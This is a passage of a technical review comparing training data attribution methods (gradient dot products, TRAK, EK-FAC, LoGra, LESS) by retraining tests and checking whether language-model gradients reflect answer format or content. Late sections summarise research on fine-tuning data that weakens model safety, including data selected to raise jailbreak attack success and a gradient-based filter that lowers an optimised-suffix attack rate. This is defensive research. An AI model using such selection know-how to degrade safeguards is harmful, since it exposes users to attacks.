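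MAGIC failed to attribute a full training run of an 86-million-parameter model. The vector it carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At that rate, 20,000 steps multiply its length by about 10³⁸, which is roughly the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, and this run had 30,518 steps. For 44.7% of the text blocks, the score was not a finite number. Limiting the vector's length removed the overflow but did not produce useful scores. The LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, and with 12 retrained models for each, neither was distinguishable from chance.

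Short windows worked much better. The researchers started from a checkpoint of the larger model, trained for 100 steps on new data, and attributed only those steps. In four such windows, from before, during and after the model learned the skill, the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99.

On the smaller model, accuracy fell quickly as the window grew. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Lee and colleagues do not name batch size or number of steps as the main cause, because the two varied together across their experiments. Deng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when choosing training data for a small digit classifier. They scored each candidate by its predicted effect several steps ahead, and the best distance rose from 5 steps to 25 as they cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of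 the effect of later training but accumulates more first-order error.

The arithmetic test also casts some doubt on the prediction that first-order scores suit short training. Using the same retrained models, Lee and colleagues evaluated a gradient dot product at each window's starting checkpoint. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows on the smaller model, and 0.13 and 0.21 in two windows on the larger one, while MAGIC's was between 0.57 and 0.99. The dot product barely predicted the effect of removing data, even though its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful. Ignoring curvature may be only part of the reason, because the models were trained with AdamW and the dot product neither followed AdamW's updates nor used any later checkpoint. A version that followed AdamW through every step but set the Hessians to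 zero would separate these causes.

Even MAGIC's accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, optimiser or damping but kept the same text blocks, the rank correlation between runs was at most 0.09. Patterns across types of data were more stable, with worked examples and isolated facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the larger model continued training without any of the worked examples, it solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when the same number of blocks was removed at random. The worked examples share the test's format, so their importance may partly reflect the layout of the answers rather than the arithmetic.

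## When has plain gradient similarity matched second-order methods?

On one small language model, gradient dot products predicted the results of retraining almost as well as influence functions did, but on another they scored only about a seventh as high. Many studies compare methods without retraining, using how well they find bad data or how similarly they rank the training set. Dot products look much better on some of these measures than on others.

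### How TRAK corrects projected gradients

Park and colleagues introduced the LDS together with a second-order method of their own, TRAK. It treats a trained network as a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example:

1. Approximate the network as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. Each example's input to this linear model is the gradient of the network's output, which for a classifier is the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)).
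2. Shorten these gradients by random projection. Call the result φ(z).
3. Apply the leave-one-out formula.
4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the others towards zero by a fixed amount.

For a single network, the third step gives

score(z, z′) = φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) (1 − p)

where p is the probability the network gives to z's label, and ΦᵀΦ is the sum of φφᵀ over the training set. Without the inverse matrix, this would be an ordinary dot product of projected gradients.

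Suppose the projection leaves two numbers per gradient. Nine training examples have φ = (2, 0), a tenth has φ = (0, 1), and the test example has φ = (1, 1). Leaving out the factor 1 − p, the dot product gives each of the nine a score of 2 and the tenth a score of 1. TRAK also uses ΦᵀΦ, which has 36 and 1 on its diagonal, so it gives each of the nine 2/36, or 0.056, and the tenth 1. Removing one of the nine should change little because the other eight have the same projected gradient, while no other example has a gradient in the tenth's direction.

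The inverse Hessian makes this kind of correction. Park and colleagues point out that replacing the Hessian in an influence function with the Gauss–Newton matrix gives the same formula. This matrix is a standard approximation that keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's output as linear in its parameters.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the error from each of TRAK's approximations when there are fewer parameters than training examples. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. The linear approximation adds a lot, but the scores can still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Projection can add significantly more error, and with too few dimensions TRAK may no longer identify the influential examples reliably.

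### Predicting the results of retraining

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, and on a BERT model that judges whether a sentence answers a question. For each dataset, they trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. TRAK had an LDS comparable to that of datamodels, which estimate influence by training thousands of models, but used less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

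TracIn, GAS and hidden-state similarity all did much worse than TRAK, as did influence functions, including a newer variant. Park and colleagues concluded that neither influence functions nor measures of gradient similarity made meaningful predictions about these networks. A tie near zero, like the one Eichin and colleagues found between TracIn and single-model TRAK, is weak evidence about whether curvature matters.

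Bae and colleagues tested networks with 560,000 to 120 million parameters on regression, image and text classification, and language modelling. Retraining on the same subset of the training data gives a different model each time, so they trained between 5 and 100 models on each of 100 subsets and averaged the outputs. In these experiments, TracIn beat influence functions only when training was brief, and SOURCE beat both. Bae and colleagues also took 100 correctly classified test examples, removed the strongest proponents of each, and retrained to see whether the prediction changed. SOURCE was again best at finding training examples whose removal changed the prediction.

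The best recent test of the curvature correction itself comes from Li and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They measured the LDS with 487 queries:

| Score | Curvature correction | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | No | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 s |
| Gradient dot product | No | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| TrackStar | Yes | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
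| LoGra | Yes | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoGra, smaller projection | Yes | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | Yes | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |

The dot product and LoGra used the same checkpoint and the same projection size. Adding the correction took about one second more for the whole query batch and raised the LDS more than fivefold. Even with a sixteenth of the storage, LoGra scored more than twice as high as the dot product.

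Li and colleagues also varied the number of curvature directions in the correction while keeping the projection the same. With no directions, the score is a plain dot product. Using a small fraction of the available directions brought the LDS close to that of the full correction. This is strong evidence that the correction caused the improvement, at least for this model.

Kreer and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They retrained it on 100 random halves of the data. The dot product had an LDS of 0.198 (standard deviation 0.109) and EK-FAC had 0.221 (standard deviation 0.125), so the difference is negligible. Both scores came from the same checkpoint and software, and only the curvature correction differed.

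However, the fine-tuning run was very short. The full dataset had 4,096 sequences, training made one pass with a batch size of 256, and each retrained model took only about eight steps. Curvature should matter least in a run like this, according to the theory of how later training changes an example's effect.

Kreer and colleagues found that EK-FAC consistently beat both the dot product and TRAK on CIFAR-10, using an image classifier of about 2 million parameters. They ran TRAK on a single checkpoint and say that averaging over several might have improved it. The LDS varied widely between repeats of the whole experiment, although the values for the dot product and EK-FAC tended to rise and fall together. One possible reason for the variation is that they computed the attribution scores on a model trained for eight passes over the data but retrained the comparison models for only one.

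The LDS figures from Kreer and colleagues may also not be comparable with those from other studies. Park and colleagues compute a correlation across retrained models for each test example, whereas the formula printed by Kreer and colleagues computes one across test examples for each retrained model. If their code follows that formula, the score partly measures whether a method identifies hard test examples.

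### Predicting one more training step

The tail-patch score measures the effect of one more training step, so it should suit the dot product. On OLMo-3-7B, the dot product's tail-patch score was 0.41 percentage points, about 75% of LoGra's 0.55. Hidden-state similarity scored only 0.14. On GPT-2, the dot product's LDS was 18% of LoGra's. The two tests used different models and data, so the change of measure may not explain the whole difference between 75% and 18%.

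Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, found that a simple word-matching search did far better than a second-order method. They trained two models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books, and traced sentences that the models had generated. Their version of the tail-patch score is the percentage change in the sentence's probability, whether up or down:

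| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

DABGO, their own method, takes ten small steps that make the generated sentence more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely. It then ranks each training example by the difference between its losses under the two resulting models. Each step divides the gradient, parameter by parameter, by an estimate of curvature, so for small steps the ranking is close to that of an influence function with a very simple Hessian, ignoring the sign. DABGO therefore belongs with the second-order methods, although it scores training examples without computing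 their individual gradients.

TrackStar did little better than chance here, although it had more than four times the dot product's LDS in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of its curvature correction that depends on the query, as TrackStar's creators had done for open-ended text. The measure may also have favored DABGO over TrackStar, because it rewards changes in either direction and DABGO ranks examples the same way. But when Berdoz and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples for four sentences from the book model and retrained it, DABGO's choices again had the largest effect. They did not test a plain gradient dot product, so BM25's success shows only that a sophisticated method can do worse than word matching.

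### Finding bad data and other practical tasks

Plain gradient similarity matches second-order methods more often when studies judge the scores by their usefulness. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared embedding similarity and four gradient-based methods on BERT models. According to the summary in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), some of the simpler gradient scores correlated highly with those that used a Hessian, while embedding similarity correlated only modestly with the gradient methods. Schoenegger and Roth still cite the study among those in which similarity scores could replace more compute-heavy ones on tasks such as finding artifacts, the accidental patterns in a dataset that a model learns to rely on.

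DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), also compares attribution methods for language models by their performance on practical tasks. According to Schoenegger and Roth, earlier studies often found similar performance from methods that use quite different information. Methods that perform equally well can still rank examples differently, because two filters can catch the same number of bad examples without catching the same ones.

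Zhang and colleagues show that a score may not need to be very accurate to be useful for some tasks. They computed scores on untrained image classifiers with random parameters, then used them to look for the 10% of labels that had been flipped in a set of 1,000 training examples. TRAK, TracIn and influence functions all did better than chance and had a positive LDS, with TRAK ahead on both measures. Representer points were close to chance at finding the flipped labels.

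The same study selected data for fine-tuning GPT-2 by keeping the 60% of examples with the highest TRAK scores. Scores from the model before fine-tuning worked about as well as scores from the fine-tuned model, and both beat random selection. This kind of selection depends only on whether an example is in the top 60%, so the order within that group makes no difference.

Hidden-state similarity is the clearest example of a method whose performance depends on the test. When the task was to find similar text, it identified training examples of the right category almost perfectly for Llama-2. But its LDS on GPT-2, which measures how well it predicts the effect of deleting training examples, was barely above zero.

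### Do the methods give similar scores?

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods directly instead of by their results on a task. Four used gradients: raw, scaled to length 1, adjusted for Adam, or adjusted with an approximate inverse Hessian. Three used the model's hidden states or attention patterns, two used separate text-embedding models, and three used word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension, and fact tracing with data from DATE-LM. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they scored 1,000 training documents.

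They measured agreement in three ways:

- Representational alignment asks whether two methods find the same pattern of similarities among the documents. Within the gradient family it was high, including between raw gradients and gradients of length 1.
- Functional alignment is the rank correlation between the two methods' scores for the same test example. It was moderate overall within families.
- Cross-method predictability asks how often one method's scores can predict which of two documents the other method ranks higher. It was high within the gradient family.

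Agreement between families was low on all three measures. The methods grouped together fairly consistently across models and tasks, so the result does not depend on one unusual model.

Schoenegger and Roth's comparison of gradient similarity with Hessian-adjusted scores is harder to interpret. They found high representational alignment and high predictability, but call the correlation between the scores "negligible". They conclude that the Hessian changes how the scores are assigned but preserves information about which of two documents matters more.

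However, the predictability test is more lenient than this suggests. For each test example, it fits a logistic regression on 1,600 pairs of documents, using the difference between their scores under one method to predict their order under the other. It then checks the predictions on 400 more pairs. The regression can learn a negative weight, so if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, it still predicts the order perfectly. Its accuracy is roughly

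(1 + |τ|) / 2

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings for that test example. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high while the average correlation is near zero, the two rankings must agree for some test examples and run in opposite directions for others.

Someone without the Hessian-based scores would not know which test examples had the reversed ranking, so high predictability on this test is weak evidence that dot products can replace Hessian-based scores. Predictability was also low in one case, between the Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted scores on general instructions. Accuracy there was 0.56, which corresponds to an absolute τ of only about 0.12. On the other tasks, accuracy was 11 to 20 percentage points higher.

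The low correlation is also surprising because the study calculated the Hessian adjustment with DataInf, and Wei and colleagues found that DataInf's scores were almost the same as dot products. Differences in damping or in the models could explain this, but Schoenegger and Roth did not investigate. They also did no retraining, so their results can show that two methods disagree but not which one is more accurate.

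### Testing the explanations for ties

One explanation is that errors in the inverse Hessian cancel out the benefit of using it. The GPT-2 results support this in part. LoGra's LDS rose from 0.137 to 0.214 and then 0.312 as its projection grew, and EK-FAC, which did not project the training gradients, reached 0.394. These scores ranged from about 2.4 times to nearly 7 times the dot product's, depending on how much information the approximation kept. However, a larger projection better preserves both the gradients and the curvature, so these figures don't isolate the effect of errors in the Hessian.

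The Bayesian influence function from Kreer and colleagues gives a clearer example of estimation error. It performed about as well as EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, but on Pythia-14M its LDS was 0.110, about half that of the dot product, even after a wide search for good settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling parameters properly in language models.

Random variation in training can also make methods look closer than they are. Suppose the choice of training subset contributes a variance of 1 to the measured outputs, and randomness in training adds a variance of 3. With one model per subset, even perfect scores would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the measured outputs. Averaging five models per subset raises this limit to 0.79, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.99. If two methods have true correlations of 0.6 and 0.3, their measured correlations with one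 model per subset would be about 0.30 and 0.15, and the smaller gap is easier to miss.

The problem is worse when researchers remove one example at a time, because the real effects are smaller. In a test with 1,024 training examples, Li and colleagues measured 50 individual removals, using 50 pairs of training runs with matched random seeds. The rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. Single-example effects were detectable, but only with many repetitions on a small dataset.

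Noise can't explain the contrast between the two language-model studies, though, because it should lower both methods' scores by about the same factor and leave their ratio roughly unchanged. The dot product had 90% of EK-FAC's LDS on Pythia-14M but only 15% on GPT-2. The tie is more likely due to the eight-step fine-tuning run. Short training doesn't guarantee a tie, however, since dot products also did poorly in the 100-step windows that Lee and colleagues studied.

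A method may also do well on a practical task despite errors that would lower its LDS. The data selection results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, as is the theoretical result that a linear approximation can be quite inaccurate and still separate influential examples from the rest. Schoenegger and Roth suggest a related explanation, that methods perform similarly because they agree on the relative importance of individual documents. They leave to future work whether their predictability measure predicts performance on any task. Because the measure does not account for reversals, a correlation between the scores might be a better starting point.

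Weak second-order baselines also explain some results. The influence functions that Park and colleagues tested did badly on deep networks, but EK-FAC did well in the later GPT-2 comparison. TrackStar's results in the two studies that tested it show how much can depend on the set-up. If a study tests only one curvature approximation and finds no benefit, the result may reflect a problem with that approximation rather than with using curvature.

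### Which comparisons are fair?

The comparison between dot products and LoGra on GPT-2 is the fairest of these, because the two scores used the same checkpoint and had equal storage and almost equal query times. EK-FAC achieved a higher LDS in the same experiment but took 20 hours of computation. The Pythia-14M comparison, which ended in a tie, was fair in its choice of model and data, but EK-FAC needed extra computation to estimate the curvature. If the dot product really is as accurate as EK-FAC in such short runs, it is the better choice.

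Comparisons with TRAK need more care. TRAK averages over several trained networks, and its scores improved with more networks in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so TRAK with a single checkpoint is a weak version of the method. Park and colleagues found that TRAK gave the best accuracy for a given amount of computation, whether measured by running time or by number of trained models. But they chose its cut-off for small scores by maximising the LDS on a set of trained models, so TRAK was partly tuned to the measure used to judge it.

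SOURCE needs about six times as much computation as an influence function. Bae and colleagues describe a version that reduces this to about three times by averaging the parameters within each of its three segments. Averaging influence-function scores over several independently trained models would use a similar amount of computation, and would be a harder baseline for SOURCE to beat than scores from a single model.

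The LDS may be an unfair test of TracIn, because TracIn describes one particular run. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for measures that evaluate attribution for an individual trained model. A low LDS still matters to anyone who wants to know the effect of removing data and retraining, but it is less relevant to someone using TracIn to find which batches lowered the loss in a finished run.

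## Do language-model gradients reflect content or format?

A multiple-choice history question and a multiple-choice physics question may produce similar gradients because both test factual knowledge, or because both answers are a single letter. The difference matters when gradient similarity is used to find training data for a particular skill. Xia and colleagues write that their selection method, LESS, "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the right kind of reasoning. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) find in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that gradients reflect the answer format much more than the task. They point out that ordinary benchmarks can't separate the two explanations, because questions that test the same ability usually share a format.

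### How LESS selects data

LESS picks fine-tuning data for a target task, using a few examples of that task:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the available data, saving a checkpoint after each of four passes.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update Adam would make for each training example and the ordinary gradient for each target example. Project both to 8,192 numbers.
3. Average the target gradients within each subtask, such as one of the 57 subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU.
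4. Take the cosine between each training update and each average gradient, multiply by the learning rate, and add up the checkpoints.
5. Give each training example its highest score on any subtask, and keep the top 5%.

Xia and colleagues applied this to about 270,000 instructions and answers. Their targets were MMLU, where the answers are letters; TydiQA, where the answer is a short span from a passage in one of several languages; and BBH, a set of reasoning problems with worked answers. The table shows Llama-2-7B's scores after training on each selection.

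| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% by word matching (BM25) | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% by hidden-state similarity | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| 5% by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| All the data | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

The adjustment for Adam adds little. In a version with a longer first stage, the average score was 50.5 with the adjustment and 49.7 with plain gradients. *GIST* argues that Adam's separate scaling of each parameter is a poor guide to LoRA training, where the parameters interact strongly.

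The scores show that LESS finds useful data, but not what makes the data useful. Xia and colleagues use individual cases to explain that. One target example is a Bengali question about when Bengal was divided. Word matching and hidden states both retrieved Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS retrieved an English question about a passage on quantum computers. Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS matched the type of reasoning. But both answers are years, 1905 and 1998, so a preference for similar answers would explain the result equally well.

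### Varying the task and the format separately

Kim and colleagues separated the two explanations by rewriting the same questions in different answer formats. They used five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of code). They put each benchmark into seven formats in three classes. Two formats require a judgement (true/false or yes/no), four require a choice among four options (marked A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4), and one requires JSON, a structured format that software can read. This produced 35 datasets, and they took 64 examples from each.

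They computed each example's gradient from the loss on the answer, leaving out the model's input and output embeddings. This prevented shared words from directly producing a match, which they do in TracIn-WE. For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine similarities between the gradients of every example in one and every example in the other.

Noise in individual gradients pulls the average cosine between gradients from two datasets towards zero, so they divided it by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each dataset. Suppose the average cosine is 0.02 between the two datasets, 0.04 within the first and 0.0625 within the second. The corrected cosine is then 0.02/√(0.04 × 0.0625) = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The correction assumes that each gradient is a direction shared across its dataset plus independent noise.

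| What the two datasets share | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Format class but not task | about 0.4 |
| Task but not format class | about 0 |
| Neither | −0.001 on average |

The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held at ten checkpoints from OLMo's pretraining, the first taken after a billion tokens, and at ten Pythia checkpoints. It held at each stage of OLMo's later training to follow instructions as well.

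This is strong evidence that gradients reflect format more than content, but it doesn't rule out an effect of content. A dataset compared with itself has a corrected cosine of exactly 1, because the average cosine is divided by itself. Two different benchmarks in the same format have a corrected cosine of about 0.4, so gradients still differ between benchmarks when the format is the same.

The near-zero result also describes what a benchmark's questions have in common, not individual questions. It is an average over 4,096 pairs of examples, of which at most 64 compare a question with its own rewritten version. Two differently formatted questions about the same fact could therefore have similar gradients without changing the average much.

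### Why short answers produce similar gradients

Kim and colleagues don't explain the mechanism, but the form of the gradient suggests one. The loss covers only the answer, so the question can affect the gradient only through the model's activations and predictions. For one token from each example, the dot product of a linear layer's gradients is (δ · δ′)(x · x′), where δ and δ′ are the error signals and x and x′ are the layer's inputs. If the error signals are orthogonal, the product is zero however similar the questions are.

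Suppose the model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.6 thinly over thousands of other words. If the answer is A, the output errors on the four letters are (−0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If it is B, they are (0.1, −0.9, 0.1, 0.1). The cosine between the errors is 1 for two questions with the same answer and −0.19 for two with different answers. If all four letters are equally common, the average is 0.11. It is positive because every example moves probability from other words to the letters. If the same question has the answer "True", the errors fall on "True" and "False" instead, and the cosine with a letter answer is close to zero.

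Shared answer words can't fully explain the similarity, because gradients from questions with options marked A–D also align with gradients from questions with options marked 1–4. The network may use much the same computation to choose an option whatever its label, so that errors on different labels become similar as they pass back through the layers.

An experiment by Yihan Wang and colleagues (2024), summarised by Kim and colleagues, fits this account. Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels in one dataset, which left little to learn except the format, and found that gradients early in fine-tuning reflected the format. Gradients should reflect content more when answers are longer, since each fact or reasoning step adds errors. Kim and colleagues tested only short answers, all in English, and JSON was their only structured format.

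### How far format explains LESS's choices

Kim and colleagues also sorted the training examples that LESS had selected by answer format. Their sorting rules agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. For each target, LESS picked the target's own format more often than its share of the data would predict:

| Target and its format | Share of all the data | Over-representation | Implied share of LESS's picks |
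|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letter answers | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH, worked reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TydiQA, short answers | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

The figure of 3.7 means that LESS selected about 18% of the available letter answers, compared with 5% of the data overall. This is less decisive than it sounds. LESS selected 13,533 examples, so it could have included all of the roughly 2,400 letter answers, but it left out four in five of them.

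Answer length provides stronger evidence for the format explanation. For MMLU, LESS selected long answers at about a fifth of the rate expected from their share of the data. The selected examples were about a seventh as long as random ones, even though cosine similarity removes the direct effect of length on gradient norms. For BBH, which has worked answers, the selected examples were about as long as random ones. However, these observations come from ordinary data, in which format and content are not separated.

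Matching the format may also be a real benefit. A model can know the answer to an MMLU question and be marked wrong for not giving a letter, so training on short answers can raise its score. Kim and colleagues accept this and dispute only the claim that LESS recognises skills. Neither study compared LESS with a random selection that had the same mix of formats. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from format alone.

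Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested whether similarity predicts the results of training. They ranked candidate examples by their similarity to a target task, divided the ranking into ten bands, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. When they measured similarity with LESS's gradients, closer bands consistently gave a lower loss on the target examples, and test scores followed the same trend on four of five tasks. Yet on four tasks, the closest band under ordinary text embeddings gave a better test score than the closest band under LESS, despite a much higher loss. One possible reason is that a model can lower its loss by learning the format of the answers without getting more of them right.

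### Evidence of more than format

Reddy and colleagues, who studied how fine-tuning weakens safety, ran a test in which format varies little. They took two models that had become harmful in unrelated conversations after training on insecure code, and collected harmful, non-coding answers from each. They checked whether gradients linked these answers more closely to 6,000 insecure programs than to 6,000 closely matched secure ones. A randomly chosen insecure program outscored a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, where chance is 50%.

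Answer format can't easily explain this difference, because the insecure and secure sets both consist of code and the harmful answers do not. But the models had been trained on the insecure programs and not on the secure ones, so part of the difference may come from how well the models already fit each set.

Schoenegger and Roth found that in fine-tuned models, the nearest neighbours by gradient often shared a structure or type of response rather than wording or topic. Refusals of unsafe requests, for example, appeared beside replies about the model's knowledge cutoff date. Hidden states and text embeddings also grouped these examples together, and the finding comes from reading only 60 pairs of neighbour lists. *GradientSpace* (2025) found that similarity between text embeddings was a poor predictor of gradient similarity across 500 pairs of sentences in Llama-2-7B, so similar meaning doesn't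 guarantee similar gradients either.

The best-known reports of abstract links come from Grosse and colleagues (2023) and Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied influence functions to pretraining documents. Kim and colleagues note that these studies compare those documents with text the model generates, rather than comparing fine-tuning examples with one another. Influence functions also correct for curvature.

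In their retraining tests, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the pretraining data of small models more closely. When the scores included a curvature correction, many high-scoring sentences that lacked the grammatical feature being tested were still relevant to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

Facts were harder. Of the top ten sentences for a fact about two things, such as Paris and France, only 19% mentioned both and 66% mentioned just one. Short fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten, and most mentioned a correct name. The researchers attribute these fragments to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives more weight to a single mention in a very short text. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest of the three gradient methods they compared.

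### What a safety filter removed

Reddy and colleagues also used gradient similarity to filter training data. They scored the examples in Tulu 3, a large fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe responses, using gradients compressed with LoRIF's rank-one factors. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained three small models on the rest. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to harmful requests (lower is better).

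| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| 20% removed by gradient similarity | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 |

The reported reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The models' other abilities mostly stayed about the same.

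Few of the removed examples look dangerous. The filter removed error messages from failed Python runs at 1.7 times the usual rate for their part of the dataset, and simple requests to write a Python function at a similar rate. It also removed English conversations and arithmetic word problems more often than usual, but tended to keep algebra and calculus problems. It removed about 40% of two collections of safety-training data, including a plain refusal of an illegal request. Reddy and colleagues propose that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they call these patterns only suggestive. Removing one type of example at a time and retraining would test the idea.

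An earlier study by He and colleagues (2024), summarised by Reddy and colleagues, found that harmless examples with gradients close to those of harmful ones were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. Fine-tuning on 100 of the selected examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for random examples. Format may therefore be part of what changes the model's behaviour. The study used gradients from only the first ten tokens of each response, where a list is easy to recognise but much of the content has not yet appeared.

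### Controls a user can run

The simplest check is to rewrite the query in another answer format and score the training data again. If most of the top examples change, the original ranking depended on the format. Ranking training examples separately within each format also helps, since Kim and colleagues' results suggest that content matters more once the format is fixed.

For data selection, the most useful baseline is a random sample with the same mix of formats and answer lengths as the gradient-based selection. Simple rules like those of Kim and colleagues can sort the training data by format to build this sample. If training on it works equally well, the gradients have contributed little beyond format. Kim and colleagues also propose converting all the training data to one answer format before selecting from it, but they have not tested whether this makes the selection depend more on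 content.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested a control that subtracts the score for a nearly identical but incorrect query. To find which training sentences taught a model "the boy hurt himself", they took each sentence's score for that query and subtracted its score for "the boy hurt herself". This cancels most of what the two queries share, including their format. The subtraction was essential for two of their four grammatical features but made little difference for the other two or for facts. It requires a user to know which version is correct and to write a close alternative, which is much easier for a short sentence than for a long answer.

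Kowal and colleagues find that using a single test example biases the results towards training data with similar wording and syntax. They avoid part of this problem by scoring training data against a trait's direction in the hidden states. That direction can still reflect format if the examples used to find it differ in format as well as in the trait.
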